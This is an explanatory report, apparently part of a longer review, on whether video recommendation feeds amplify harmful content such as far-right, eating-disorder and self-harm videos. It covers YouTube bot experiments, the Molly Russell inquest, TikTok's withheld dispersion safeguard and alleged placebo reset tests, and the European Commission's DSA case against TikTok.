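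Such feedback can be rare. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of viewing by 27,000 Kuaishou users. Only 29% had pressed "do not recommend" or "report" at least once, and more than 95% of those had flagged fewer than one video in a hundred. About 8% later saw a video they had already flagged.

People had also watched the flagged videos about as fully as the others, so nobody could have told from watching time which videos they objected to. De Toni and colleagues propose using the rare flags to limit the expected share of unwanted videos. Their method replaces risky recommendations with videos that the user has already watched without flagging. That could help people who object to what they see, but it could offer Ines the same exercise videos again, because she watched them to the end and never flagged them.

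## Separating the algorithm's share from the user's choices on YouTube

People may seldom object to their feeds because the feeds contain what they would have looked for anyway. On this sceptical view, what people see depends mostly on what they already want. Ines wanted to lose belly fat before the app recommended anything, and she could have kept searching without recommendations.

Online shops face the same question. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) describes someone who goes to Amazon for winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. By counting such clicks, analysts had estimated that recommendations produce 10–30% of a site's activity. But a person who needs gloves may also need a hat, and might have searched for one anyway. The count therefore overstates what the recommendations caused, possibly by a lot. Correcting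 it requires knowing what the same shopper would have done without them. The most developed attempts to estimate this for video feeds concern politics.

### Replaying a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts that first watched the same videos as a real person, in the same order. One account then continued with that person's later viewing, while the others clicked on recommendations according to a fixed rule. All the accounts had the same viewing history up to that point, so the comparison isolates the difference between the person's choices and the rule.

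The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and the researchers took stretches of 120 videos from their records. They scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and counted it as far-right if it was more than 0.16, or two standard deviations, to the right of zero, the middle of the scale. Only 144 stretches, about 1% of those that included any news, were heavy in far-right videos. The experiment used 93 of these, including all 17 with the most far-right videos, plus 32 centrist stretches for comparison.

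Four accounts watched the first 60 videos of each stretch. The control account then watched the person's next 60. Of the other three, one always chose the top recommendation beside the current video, one chose at random from the first 30 there, and one chose at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers ran most of these comparisons two or three times, because YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts.

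For centrist users, all four accounts ended up with similar videos. For far-right users, the three accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the control. Twenty more far-right videos among the person's first 60 widened this gap by half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap did not change over the next 60 steps, so there was no sign of a gradual shift towards more extreme videos. A further test with far-left users gave similar results.

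Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at bursts, in which someone watches several far-right videos in quick succession. Earlier work had found that people go on to watch more of them after a burst, which could mean that YouTube overreacts to it. If so, the accounts that followed recommendations should also have moved toward more far-right videos. Instead, the gap between them and the control widened, because users were choosing more far-right videos than YouTube was recommending to them. This part of the experiment is the closest to Ines's first evening, and its result supports the sceptics.

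### Thirty videos to change the subject

A second experiment measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to an account that has stopped watching them. Accounts replayed either 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 far-right histories, then switched to a centrist's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the recommendations beside the player after 30 to 40 centrist videos, whichever history the account had started with. On the homepage, the average leaning of the recommendations was moderate after about 30 centrist videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. They faded more slowly for accounts that had replayed 120 far-right videos.

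That is good news for someone whose interests change. But the experiment also supports the recommendation link, because what an account watched determined what YouTube offered. An account that continued with the far-right history kept getting recommendations beside the player that were almost as partisan as before, while an account with the same first 30 videos stopped getting them after it switched. Ines does not switch, and a TikTok feed is probably more like the homepage than the list beside a playing video, since the feed has no current video to match.

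The speed may also be particular to these conditions. The accounts halved people's viewing times and compressed months of activity into two or three days. They ran on desktop computers in early 2023, and nobody can now rerun the test on the system YouTube had before its 2019 changes, which it said cut the watching of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%.

### Moderate compared with what?

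Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role". Their control account replays the videos that a real person watched with YouTube's recommendations switched on. The person probably reached some of those videos by clicking recommendations, yet the researchers attribute the whole gap between this account and the others to the person's preference.

Suppose YouTube offers 30 videos, six of them far-right, and a user always picks one of the six. All the videos the user watches are far-right, compared with an average of 20% for an account that picks at random. By this comparison, the recommender has a moderating effect, even though it offered every video the user watched.

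The same could happen to Ines. Suppose dieting videos would make up 2% of her feed if the app ignored her history, but they now make up 20%, and her own searches bring the total to 30% of what she watches. An account that copied her history and then relied on the feed would see fewer dieting videos than she does, but ten times as many as an app without her history would show. The bots provide good evidence that YouTube did not lead these far-right users further than they went by themselves. To measure how much it helped keep them watching far-right videos, researchers would need a different comparison, using an account whose history YouTube could not use.

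Comparing recommendations with a user's own history is generally a lenient test. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares recommendation lists with how often each user had already chosen items that carry warnings, such as those for gore. Personalised lists amplified these items least in both datasets studied. A list of the most popular items amplified them most in one dataset, and a random list did in the other. Personalisation protects people who avoid gore, but a list that matches a user's history can still be harmful if that history is the problem.

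### The amplification paradox

Two kinds of research on YouTube seemed to contradict each other. Automated accounts that clicked on whatever the site recommended drifted towards partisan and conspiratorial videos, while records of real users suggested that people mostly reached such videos by other routes, such as links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, call this the amplification paradox and use a simulation to explain how both findings can be true.

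The model has 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. Each user gets a fixed amount of value from each item, and the topics at either end appeal strongly to only a few people. The recommender offers 20 items at a time, based on what the ten most similar users have consumed. When a simulated newcomer starts with one far-right item and then picks at random, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When newcomers favour items they value, those who start in the centre rarely choose or receive far-right items. An automated account that clicks without regard to preference therefore follows paths that most people would leave at the first step.

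To decide whether a topic is amplified, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare consumption with what the user would pick from the whole catalogue:

relative utility = total utility of the topic's items ÷ total utility of all items

On average, users consumed extreme topics less than this benchmark, so the recommender reduced their exposure to them.

The benchmark can be misleading if the feed changes what a user is drawn to. If a catalogue has 100 videos, ten of them about dieting, and each dieting video attracts Ines three times as strongly as any other, her benchmark is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%. If shame doubles that attraction, the benchmark rises to 60 ÷ 150, or 40%. A feed that leads her to watch 35% dieting videos would count as amplifying them under the first benchmark but suppressing them under the second, even if the feed had caused the shame. The simulation avoids this problem because its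 users' preferences never change, but for the same reason it cannot include the suspected loop. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof" and suggest letting recommendations shape preferences in later models.

They also stress that the result depends on how niche a topic is. It would apply equally to videos on Japanese carpentry. Pro-anorexia videos are niche, so most people would ignore them if offered. Flat stomachs are a mainstream topic, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect ordinary viewers to turn down exercise and beauty videos.

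The criticism applies to many tests of eating-disorder content, but a blind test can still track a platform over time if its script stays the same. According to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that harmful eating-disorder videos made up one in nine of YouTube's recommendations to its simulated 13-year-old girls in 2026, down from one in three in 2024. If the two tests were alike, that is a real improvement, though neither figure measures the proportion that real girls receive.

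### Two million people with a random feed

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment on real users in India, run with a platform similar to TikTok (pseudonym TipTop). The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts for two million randomly chosen users, while six million others kept the usual ranking. Kalra then counted "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that software rated as abusive, many of them attacks on India's Muslim minority.

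Over a month, the random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people viewed by 27% on average. The number fell by 49%, from 38 to about 19, among those who had previously seen the most, and rose from 10 to 13 among those who had seen the fewest. Those who had seen the most also used the app less and viewed 23% fewer posts of any kind, which explains part of their drop, but the toxic share of what they viewed still fell by about a third. Personalisation on this platform therefore brought more harmful material to the people already most exposed to it, which is hard to reconcile with a moderating role.

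Kalra nevertheless sides with the sceptics about users, concluding that their tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what the feed doesn't show them. People with the random feed were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and the heaviest viewers reported spending more time on other platforms. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes. This suggests that cutting the supply of dieting videos might send Ines elsewhere, at least for the first month. It would also be costly for a company, since time on the app fell by 35%.

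### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

None of the experiments with automated accounts could measure whether recommendations change the viewer. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that tested YouTube's feedback buttons) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In the first three, participants used a site that looked like YouTube, watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, and chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Depending on the participant's group, either two or three of the four shared the slant of the last video, and the rest opposed it. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average. They answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again straight afterwards, and the researchers combined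 the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer liberal videos. In two of the comparisons among moderates, viewing time also changed, rising by 7.3 minutes in one and falling by 4.9 minutes in the other. Opinions barely changed, and the clearest effects were in the third experiment, where conservatives became 0.03 points more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 points more conservative. A shift of 0.03 is equivalent to about one person in eight moving one step on every five-point question.

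The fourth experiment showed 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, which either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on opinion. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of exposure, or on a small and susceptible group.

### From politics to distress

That last caveat is central for body image and self-harm. If 2% of participants had moved a full step on every question and nobody else had moved, the average would have changed by 0.005, too little for the first three experiments, which could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. A feed that badly hurt one teenager in fifty could therefore look harmless in a study of this kind. This objection applies less to the bot experiments, because Hosseinmardi's team chose rare, heavy viewers. A similar study of distress would have to find its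 equivalent of those 17 histories, and researchers could not identify them from viewing data alone.

Effects on opinion are also a poor guide to effects on mood. People have usually held their views on gun control for years, whereas in Gurtala and Fardouly's experiment, viewing attractive women for less than two minutes lowered students' satisfaction with their own appearance. Even in politics, emotional content may matter more than slant. Commenting on a later experiment with X's feed, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that changing the ideological content people see often does little, while interventions aimed at animosity have a measurable effect. The small effects on opinion are therefore weak evidence against the exposure link.

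The biggest difficulty is the word "preference", which in the bot study means whatever a person watches beyond what the rule would have selected. The word fits a far-right viewer who seeks out a favourite channel, but at best it only partly describes why someone with an eating disorder watches videos she cannot resist and expects to be unhelpful. Her demand for them can be real, and can explain much of her exposure, without being a reason to supply more. It also isn't independent of the feed if the feed is one of the things making her miserable.

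No one appears to have published a study that uses counterfactual bots on self-harm or body-image content. Hosseinmardi's project page, *Counterfactual Experiment Design*, describes an ongoing study that applies the method to adolescent mood, but gives no results. Jamie and colleagues' help-seeking test on TikTok came from the same laboratory, but it used new accounts that weren't based on any real person's history. *PersonaAct* (2026) is closer in method, since it trains simulated users on real people's short-video browsing, but it studies the narrowing of feeds in general. It finds that platforms differ in how strongly their recommendations resist a change in behaviour, so TikTok may not stop recommending a subject within 30 videos of such a change.

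Moving the method to TikTok would require a different rule, because YouTube offers a list to pick from, while TikTok plays the next video automatically and the user's main choice is how long to watch. Two accounts could start with copies of Ines's history. One would then copy her later watching times, and the other would watch every video for the same few seconds. If the first received many more dieting videos, the cause would be her lingering. Kaplan and colleagues have already copied viewing histories between TikTok accounts, and the archives that Orben's team collected from young people in Britain could supply real histories. Researchers would also need to know how the people whose histories they used felt on the days they lingered.

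## TikTok's withheld safeguard and the records of two teenagers' feeds

The YouTube experiments copied the viewing histories of people whose moods nobody had recorded. Investigations into the deaths of two teenagers instead produced detailed records of each teenager's feed, along with some knowledge of their lives. These records can show what a platform delivered and when, but not what the same teenager would have seen or felt with different software. The second investigation also revealed an experiment on millions of TikTok users that could have helped to show this.

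### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In September 2022 an inquest, the public hearing that establishes how someone died, examined her use of Instagram and Pinterest. In her last six months she saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Molly's Inquest*. Of these, 2,100 related to depression, self-harm or suicide, which is 13% of the total, or 11 to 12 posts a day.

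These figures leave out every post she looked at without responding. Leigh Day's *A family’s battle against the tech giants*, an account by the family's lawyer, says Pinterest's records showed even when Molly had only paused on a post. Meta supplied less thorough records of her Instagram use, redacted many of them and held back more than 1,200 posts until less than a month before the inquest. The Instagram count may therefore omit much of the behaviour that shaped her feed.

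Her own Pinterest collections included one called Stay Strong, which tended to be more positive, and another that was much more downbeat, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*. Like the adults in recovery whom Saukko interviewed, she seems to have used the site both for encouragement and for material that could make her feel worse.

Police who examined her phone also found that Instagram's algorithm had recommended 476 accounts to her, 34 of which had sad or depressive content, according to Campaign Asia. Those 34 are 7% of the accounts, but a single account can supply hundreds of posts, so the figure does not show how much of what she saw came from recommendations. Pinterest emailed her recommendations under the heading "10 depression pins you might like", which could reach her when she was not using the site.

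The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly died from self-harm while she had depression and was suffering "the negative effects of on-line content". In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, Walker (2022) found that algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. He thought it likely that the material had worsened her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", but he did not put a figure on that contribution. He also found that she was already ill when she saw the material, so he did not attribute her depression to the platforms.

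His finding on the exposure link rested partly on the testimony of a child psychiatrist, Navin Venugopal, who said the posts would have made her feel more hopeless. This was an informed judgement about one girl, which an experiment's average result cannot provide. But nobody had measured her mood from day to day, so the inquest could not determine whether low mood led to more such posts, which then lowered her mood further.

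Judson Hoffman, a Pinterest executive, admitted that the site had not been safe when Molly used it. Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, said the posts she was shown were safe and often a "cry for help", but apologised for some that had broken Instagram's rules. Walker then asked the government to consider, among other things, an independent regulator, the use of algorithms to supply content to children, and keeping records of what children view.

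The official record, Walker's *Molly Russell* (2022), shows that all four companies that received his report replied. Meta (2022) replied that it was trying to balance letting people discuss mental health against preventing them from seeing sensitive content. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Molly's father, Ian Russell, was disappointed by the replies and saw no "significant change in direction" at Meta.

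### TikTok's review of Chase Nasca's account

Chase Nasca, from Bayport, New York, was 16 when he died by suicide in February 2022. In March 2023 TikTok staff reviewed his account in a 14-page document. The document later went to the opposing side in litigation and is under court seal, but Bloomberg Businessweek disclosed its contents in August 2026. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* summarises the Bloomberg report.

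The staff examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his final two weeks, an average of 540 a day, which is well over twice as many as the patients in the Melbourne study received. The staff found that 73% of the videos had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles and did not break TikTok's rules. Almost 10% did break them, by normalising suicide or self-harm, according to Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*. Removing every video that broke the rules would therefore have left the 73% in his feed.

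The published reports do not compare the 73% with the share of an ordinary teenager's feed that the same reviewers would have classed as "sadness", a category that could include break-up songs and football defeats. The reviewers also knew how he had died, which may have affected how they judged borderline videos. Neither problem is likely to account for such a high share, since even the engaged accounts in the help-seeking test levelled off at about 45% mental-health videos.

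The review is much weaker evidence about why he died. Senator Marsha Blackburn described him as a happy boy with no mental health issues whom the videos changed within a short time. That may be true, but a list of videos cannot establish it, because a boy who was already in distress and lingered on videos that matched his mood could have produced the same list. The videos could also have worsened distress he already had, as in the suspected feedback loop.

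TikTok's "filter bubble prevention strategies", its staff wrote about his feed, "did not take effect on this user by design".

### How dispersion works

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that may be harmful when watched repeatedly, including videos about sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting. These strategies are an early form of dispersion.

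Unlike ordinary ranking, a safeguard of this kind must identify what a video is about and track how many videos of a given type, such as sad ones, the user has recently received. When there have been too many, it must replace the next one with something else, even if that video has the highest score. Identifying what a video is about is the harder step, as Meta found with the sensitive posts that its screening tools missed.

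Much also depends on whether the software reduces the number of such videos or only spreads them out. If 18 of every 100 videos in Ines's feed are about dieting, TikTok could break up the clusters by putting at least four other videos between each one and the next, but she would still see all 18.

A limit on the total share of dieting videos would do more. In the small model, her distress was 16 after the remark in the changing room, with dieting videos at that 18%. If the app never let them exceed 10%, her distress would settle at 12. The app could then no longer respond to extra distress with extra videos, so a second, equally hurtful remark would add only 5 points instead of 10. Unlike a reset, a limit keeps working while it is in force. It is disputed whether TikTok's version achieves anything similar, and the European Commission's preliminary view is that dispersion is ineffective.

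### When the experiment took place

TikTok withheld the safeguard from about 10% of its American users, roughly 15 million people, and compared them with the rest. Nasca was one of the 15 million. Reports differ on whether the experiment took place in 2021, 2022 or 2023.

Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) dates the start of the test to 2021, the year TikTok also changed its algorithm. But according to Carville's *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (2026), TikTok randomly selected Nasca on 25 January 2022. A subheading in the Spanish version, *Senadores de EE.UU. exigen respuestas a TikTok sobre un experimento “depravado”*, dates the experiment to 2023. This is almost certainly a mistake, as 2023 was the year of the internal review.

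The other two dates are compatible. TikTok's staff called the experiment a "backtest", meaning a test that withholds a change from some users when most already have it. TikTok may have begun testing in late 2021, given the safeguard to most users, and selected Nasca's group the following January. The test lasted up to a year, so most of it probably fell in 2022. The exact start and end dates are not public.

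The reports also disagree about whether TikTok left the 15 million on the old version or switched the safeguard off for them. The order of events matters because it determines whether Nasca lost a protection that was already working on his account before 25 January or never received one.

### What random assignment could have shown

Random selection removes the main weakness of the Melbourne and Meta comparisons, whose groups differed from the start. With 15 million people in the group without the safeguard and about 135 million in the other, sad teenagers, personal trainers and people who linger on bad news would have been almost equally common in both. If the group without the safeguard then received more videos about loneliness, the missing safeguard caused the difference.

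This would measure amplification against one alternative, a feed with dispersion. It would not measure the effect of personalisation as a whole, which Kalra's random feed in India came closer to doing. But it would test the recommendation link on real people instead of simulated accounts.

TikTok could also have run most of a test of the whole loop on the same two groups by asking a sample of each how they felt and checking how long they lingered on each sad video. The survey would have needed far fewer than 15 million people. Around 6,300 answers from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in mood of 0.05 standard deviations, about half the size of the associations Kelly and Sharot found. If the safeguard spared one person in fifty a drop of a full standard deviation and did nothing for anyone else, the average difference would be 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting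 it would take about 39,000 people in each group.

TikTok's interest was at least partly commercial. According to Carville, the staff who reviewed Nasca's account described the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and "core metrics". The Next Web reports that the company wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky", meaning less able to keep people coming back.

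A very large group does help answer that question. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of users open the app on a given day. Comparing 10% of users with the rest could reliably detect a fall to 59.96%, while comparing 1% with the rest could reliably detect a fall to 59.89%. The larger group would have let TikTok detect a loss of a few hundredths of a percentage point, while leaving more than 13 million additional people without the safeguard.

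No results appear to be public on how the safeguard affected exposure, well-being or daily use. TikTok also tested a different tool, a prompt that appeared by default after 60 minutes of use. It cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to court documents described in OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024).

Even full results would not show how dispersion would have affected Nasca, because an experiment estimates the average effect on a group, and no one can observe the same person both with and without it. If TikTok had found that dispersion halved the number of sad videos, it would be reasonable to think that he would have seen far fewer, but it would still be uncertain whether he would have lived.

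### The senators' questions and TikTok's replies

On 19 August 2026, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), two senators who sponsor a bill on children's safety online, wrote to TikTok's chief executives and called the decision to withhold the safeguard "depraved". They accepted that testing a feature's effectiveness is common practice, but objected that TikTok seemed fixated on how much safety would reduce engagement and that the people it left unprotected included minors.

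Their 13 questions include requests for the experiment's dates, the number of minors in each group, every metric TikTok used, and the complete results on whether the safeguard reduced exposure to repetitive content. They also asked whether TikTok still withholds protections from minors to measure the effect on its business. TikTok had until 1 September to answer. It did not respond to Carville's request for comment on the letter.

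TikTok has said that the 2022 test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. A spokesperson told Businessweek that the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and expressed sympathy for bereaved families. In a court filing in the New York case described below, TikTok confirmed that in some tests part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users.

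That denial is hard to reconcile with TikTok's promotion of the safeguard. If dispersion protects people, the users without it were less safe than the others. If it does not, the tests did no harm, but TikTok has been presenting an ineffective feature as a protection. The company could fairly answer that in 2022 it did not yet know whether dispersion worked, but since it ran the experiment, it should know by now.

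Nasca's parents sued TikTok in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and an appeal is pending.

### Alleged placebo versions of a reset

In October 2026 a court unsealed further allegations in a lawsuit that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, brought against TikTok in 2024. The allegations concern "Algo Refresh", a control meant to let users clear unwanted recommendations and start again. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes the claims. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

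According to the complaint, TikTok repeatedly ran "ghost" or placebo tests in 2023 on thousands of users, including children, who had tried to refresh their feeds. These users believed the refresh had worked, but nothing changed. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who received the working version to see how the refresh affected time on the platform and advertising revenue. The complaint also alleges that the working version had only a temporary effect, although TikTok told users it would reset the algorithm.

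A placebo does have a scientific purpose here. People who ask for a reset are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of the reset with the reasons for wanting it. Pressing the button may also change what people do next, for instance by making them more careful about which videos they linger on. Giving some of the people who press it a dummy version separates these effects from the effect of the software. Mozilla gave its control group on YouTube a dummy button for a similar reason.

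But Mozilla's participants had volunteered for research. If New York's account is accurate, TikTok's users had asked for help with their feeds, and the company let them think they had received it. Suppose Ines finally decides that the dieting videos are bad for her and presses the button, when she might otherwise have deleted the app. When the same videos return, she may conclude that nothing she does makes a difference, or that she is to blame for watching.

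The complaint alleges that a TikTok product manager working on digital well-being raised a similar objection at the time, writing in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". TikTok could have learned much of what it wanted without deceiving anyone. It could have told users that the refresh would start within a week, picked each user's start day at random, and compared users who were still waiting with those whose feeds had already changed.

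### Arguments over holdout groups for safety features

The best argument for holdout groups is that safeguards often fail. Only a test showed how little the 60-minute prompt did, although the idea sounds sensible. Safeguards can also backfire, as may have happened when the platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* tried to improve users' digital well-being. A company that gives a new feature to everyone at once may never learn whether it failed or backfired, because school holidays and fashions also affect use of the app.

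A company that withholds a safeguard from a tenth of its users attracts more attention than one that never builds it, although the latter leaves all its users without it. If courts and legislators punish only companies that withhold a safeguard they have built, others may decide not to test their safeguards, or not to build them.

Critics can accept all this and still object to how TikTok ran the experiment. In medicine, researchers may give some patients an older treatment if experts are uncertain which treatment is better for the patients. TikTok may well have been uncertain whether dispersion helped users, but uncertainty about its effect on the number of daily active users does not justify leaving a sixteen-year-old without a protection that the company expects to work. Patients in trials also give consent. TikTok had announced that it was testing the safeguard but had not told users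 that some of them would go without it.

A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common in the industry, but that this one had too large a control group and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok did not respond directly to these points. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* also calls the 90/10 split odd compared with how Google tries out new features. The size of the split is stranger than its direction, since a test that follows a launch would naturally leave most users with the change.

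TikTok's own staff reached a similar view of the size. Their review recommended a control group of less than 1% and a test of seven days. Compared with 10% of users for a full year, that would reduce the time people spend without the safeguard by a factor of more than 500. They noted that a 1% group would still leave at least 1.8 million Americans without it. (That figure implies 180 million users, more than the 150 million behind the estimate for 2022.)

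The shorter test's seven days may be enough to count how many sad videos people receive, but a strong loop could take much longer to have its full effect. Excluding minors is also a limitation, since the safeguard is mainly for them and adults may respond differently.

Some designs reduce this conflict. A company could run a long test with a small group of consenting adults and give the safeguard immediately to anyone whose feed passes a set limit. It could compare a strong version of dispersion with a weaker one, so that everyone gets some protection. For teenagers, it could introduce the feature region by region in random order, which would delay the protection for some by a few weeks. Each option makes the results less precise, but a company with 150 million users would still have enough data to measure the effect well.

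None of these designs would justify a test whose results stay private, because people in a holdout group bear a risk so that others can benefit from what the company learns. Four years after TikTok's experiment, researchers, parents and regulators still do not have its findings on exposure.

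## The European Commission's case against TikTok's feed

EU law requires TikTok to examine how its feed may harm people and to reduce that risk. The European Commission, which enforces this duty, announced a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026 that TikTok had failed to do either. The case concerns what the Commission calls the "rabbit hole effect". The Commission says the For You feed recommends more of a type of content the more a user interacts with it, and that this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said they knew of no regulator anywhere that had taken such enforcement action before.

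### Duties to assess and reduce risk

The duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok had 159 million in 2025, according to *TikTok and EU regulation* (Mildebrath and Daale, 2025).

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including harm to minors and to people's mental well-being, and consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes. Under Article 35, they must adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures tailored to the risks they have found, so deleting every illegal video may not be enough to comply.

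Article 34 covers foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, so the Commission does not have to prove that the feed made anyone ill or that all three links of the suspected loop exist. It could also win on Article 34 alone if TikTok's analysis was careless, even if TikTok's safeguards turned out to work. A final decision against TikTok would therefore not settle whether the loop exists or makes users ill.

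The law firm Slaughter and May complains that the two articles rely on "self-incrimination", because a company must explain why its platform is dangerous and the Commission then decides whether it has done enough. The firm would have expected the law or official guidance to define the risks clearly. The complaint is reasonable because neither article specifies how many similar videos are too many. But TikTok has far better data than any legislator for working out a limit.

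### What "preliminary" means

Before the Commission makes a final decision, TikTok can inspect its file and reply to the preliminary finding in writing. The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. It may then issue a non-compliance decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The amount would depend on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to IT-Online.

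*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, puts the maximum fine at about €10 billion. Actual fines have been much smaller. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

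The case may also end without a fine. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that TikTok settled an earlier dispute over advertising by making binding commitments, and that the Commission says its aim is again to fix the problem. The proceedings, which have no deadline, began in February 2024, and by early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced a final decision or an agreement on the feed. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that the Commission can order interim measures if users risk serious harm. Such an order would protect people sooner, but it could force TikTok to redesign its feed before the Commission had considered its defence.

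### Twenty thousand lawful videos

Officials told journalists that investigators had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. Investigators had also examined some 20,000 videos with help from psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in system design, Martin reports. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, which one official called the "least harmful". These included "what I eat in a day" videos and "SkinnyTok", a trend that celebrates being thin.

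This choice keeps the case focused on repetition, so TikTok cannot answer that its moderators should have removed more videos. Most of what Chase Nasca saw in his last two weeks was also within the rules. But the milder each video is, the more the argument for harm depends on the cumulative effect of many, which the short experiments on body image did not measure. A psychiatrist may judge, probably correctly, that hundreds of videos about small meals would be bad for someone with anorexia, but that judgement would not measure the effect.

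The figure of 20,000 videos is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Accounts in the help-seeking test watched about 290 videos each in a week, so about 70 of them would reach 20,000 in that time. A single typical patient from the Melbourne study would reach it in three and a half months. The number of accounts or people and the feed that investigators used for comparison matter more, but the Commission has published neither.

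Officials say they must keep their test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. The concern is realistic, since a company that knew how the test accounts behaved could recognise them and show them less harmful content. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the accounts were simulated or real, what they watched, which buttons they pressed or how often the experts disagreed about a video. The help-seeking test included no accounts that had not searched, which undermined one of its main conclusions, and readers could see this only because the researchers had published their design. The Commission could release the number of accounts, the comparison results and the error rates without revealing its scripts.

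One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for the recommendation link, because researchers can vary what an account watches and record what TikTok then recommends. Nothing public suggests that investigators measured anyone's mood, so the evidence on the exposure link seems to come from the experts and existing research.

### Safeguards that wear off

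The Commission concludes that TikTok's own tools for breaking the loop do not work. It says that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the press release, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the button is weak because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' "choice to see less of certain content".

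The small model would predict the finding on refreshing, since a reset leaves the strength of the loop unchanged. The finding on "not interested" is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the button outweighed viewing time. But that test was short, so the effect could fade over weeks of ordinary use. The Commission has not said how long "a while" is. If its claim about viewing time covers the first few hundred videos after a user presses the button, the experiment contradicts it.

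TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", said they distort "our platform's architecture", and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026). It did not identify a specific error in its public statement. In February, it had similarly called the Commission's separate findings on addictive design "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

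TikTok could answer the criticism of its safeguards with data showing how many dieting videos people receive in the month after they reject one, including people who later linger on another. It could also publish the exposure results of its American test of dispersion, in which it withheld that safeguard from a tenth of its users.

### "Concentrated content" in TikTok's risk assessment

In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok calls repeated exposure to similar videos "Concentrated Content", according to Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026). TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. The Commission agrees that TikTok identified some of the problems but says the company failed to analyse them properly.

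TikTok rated concentrated content only as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also included very long use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's severity as medium-high and the probability of harm as likely. It rated the overall risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

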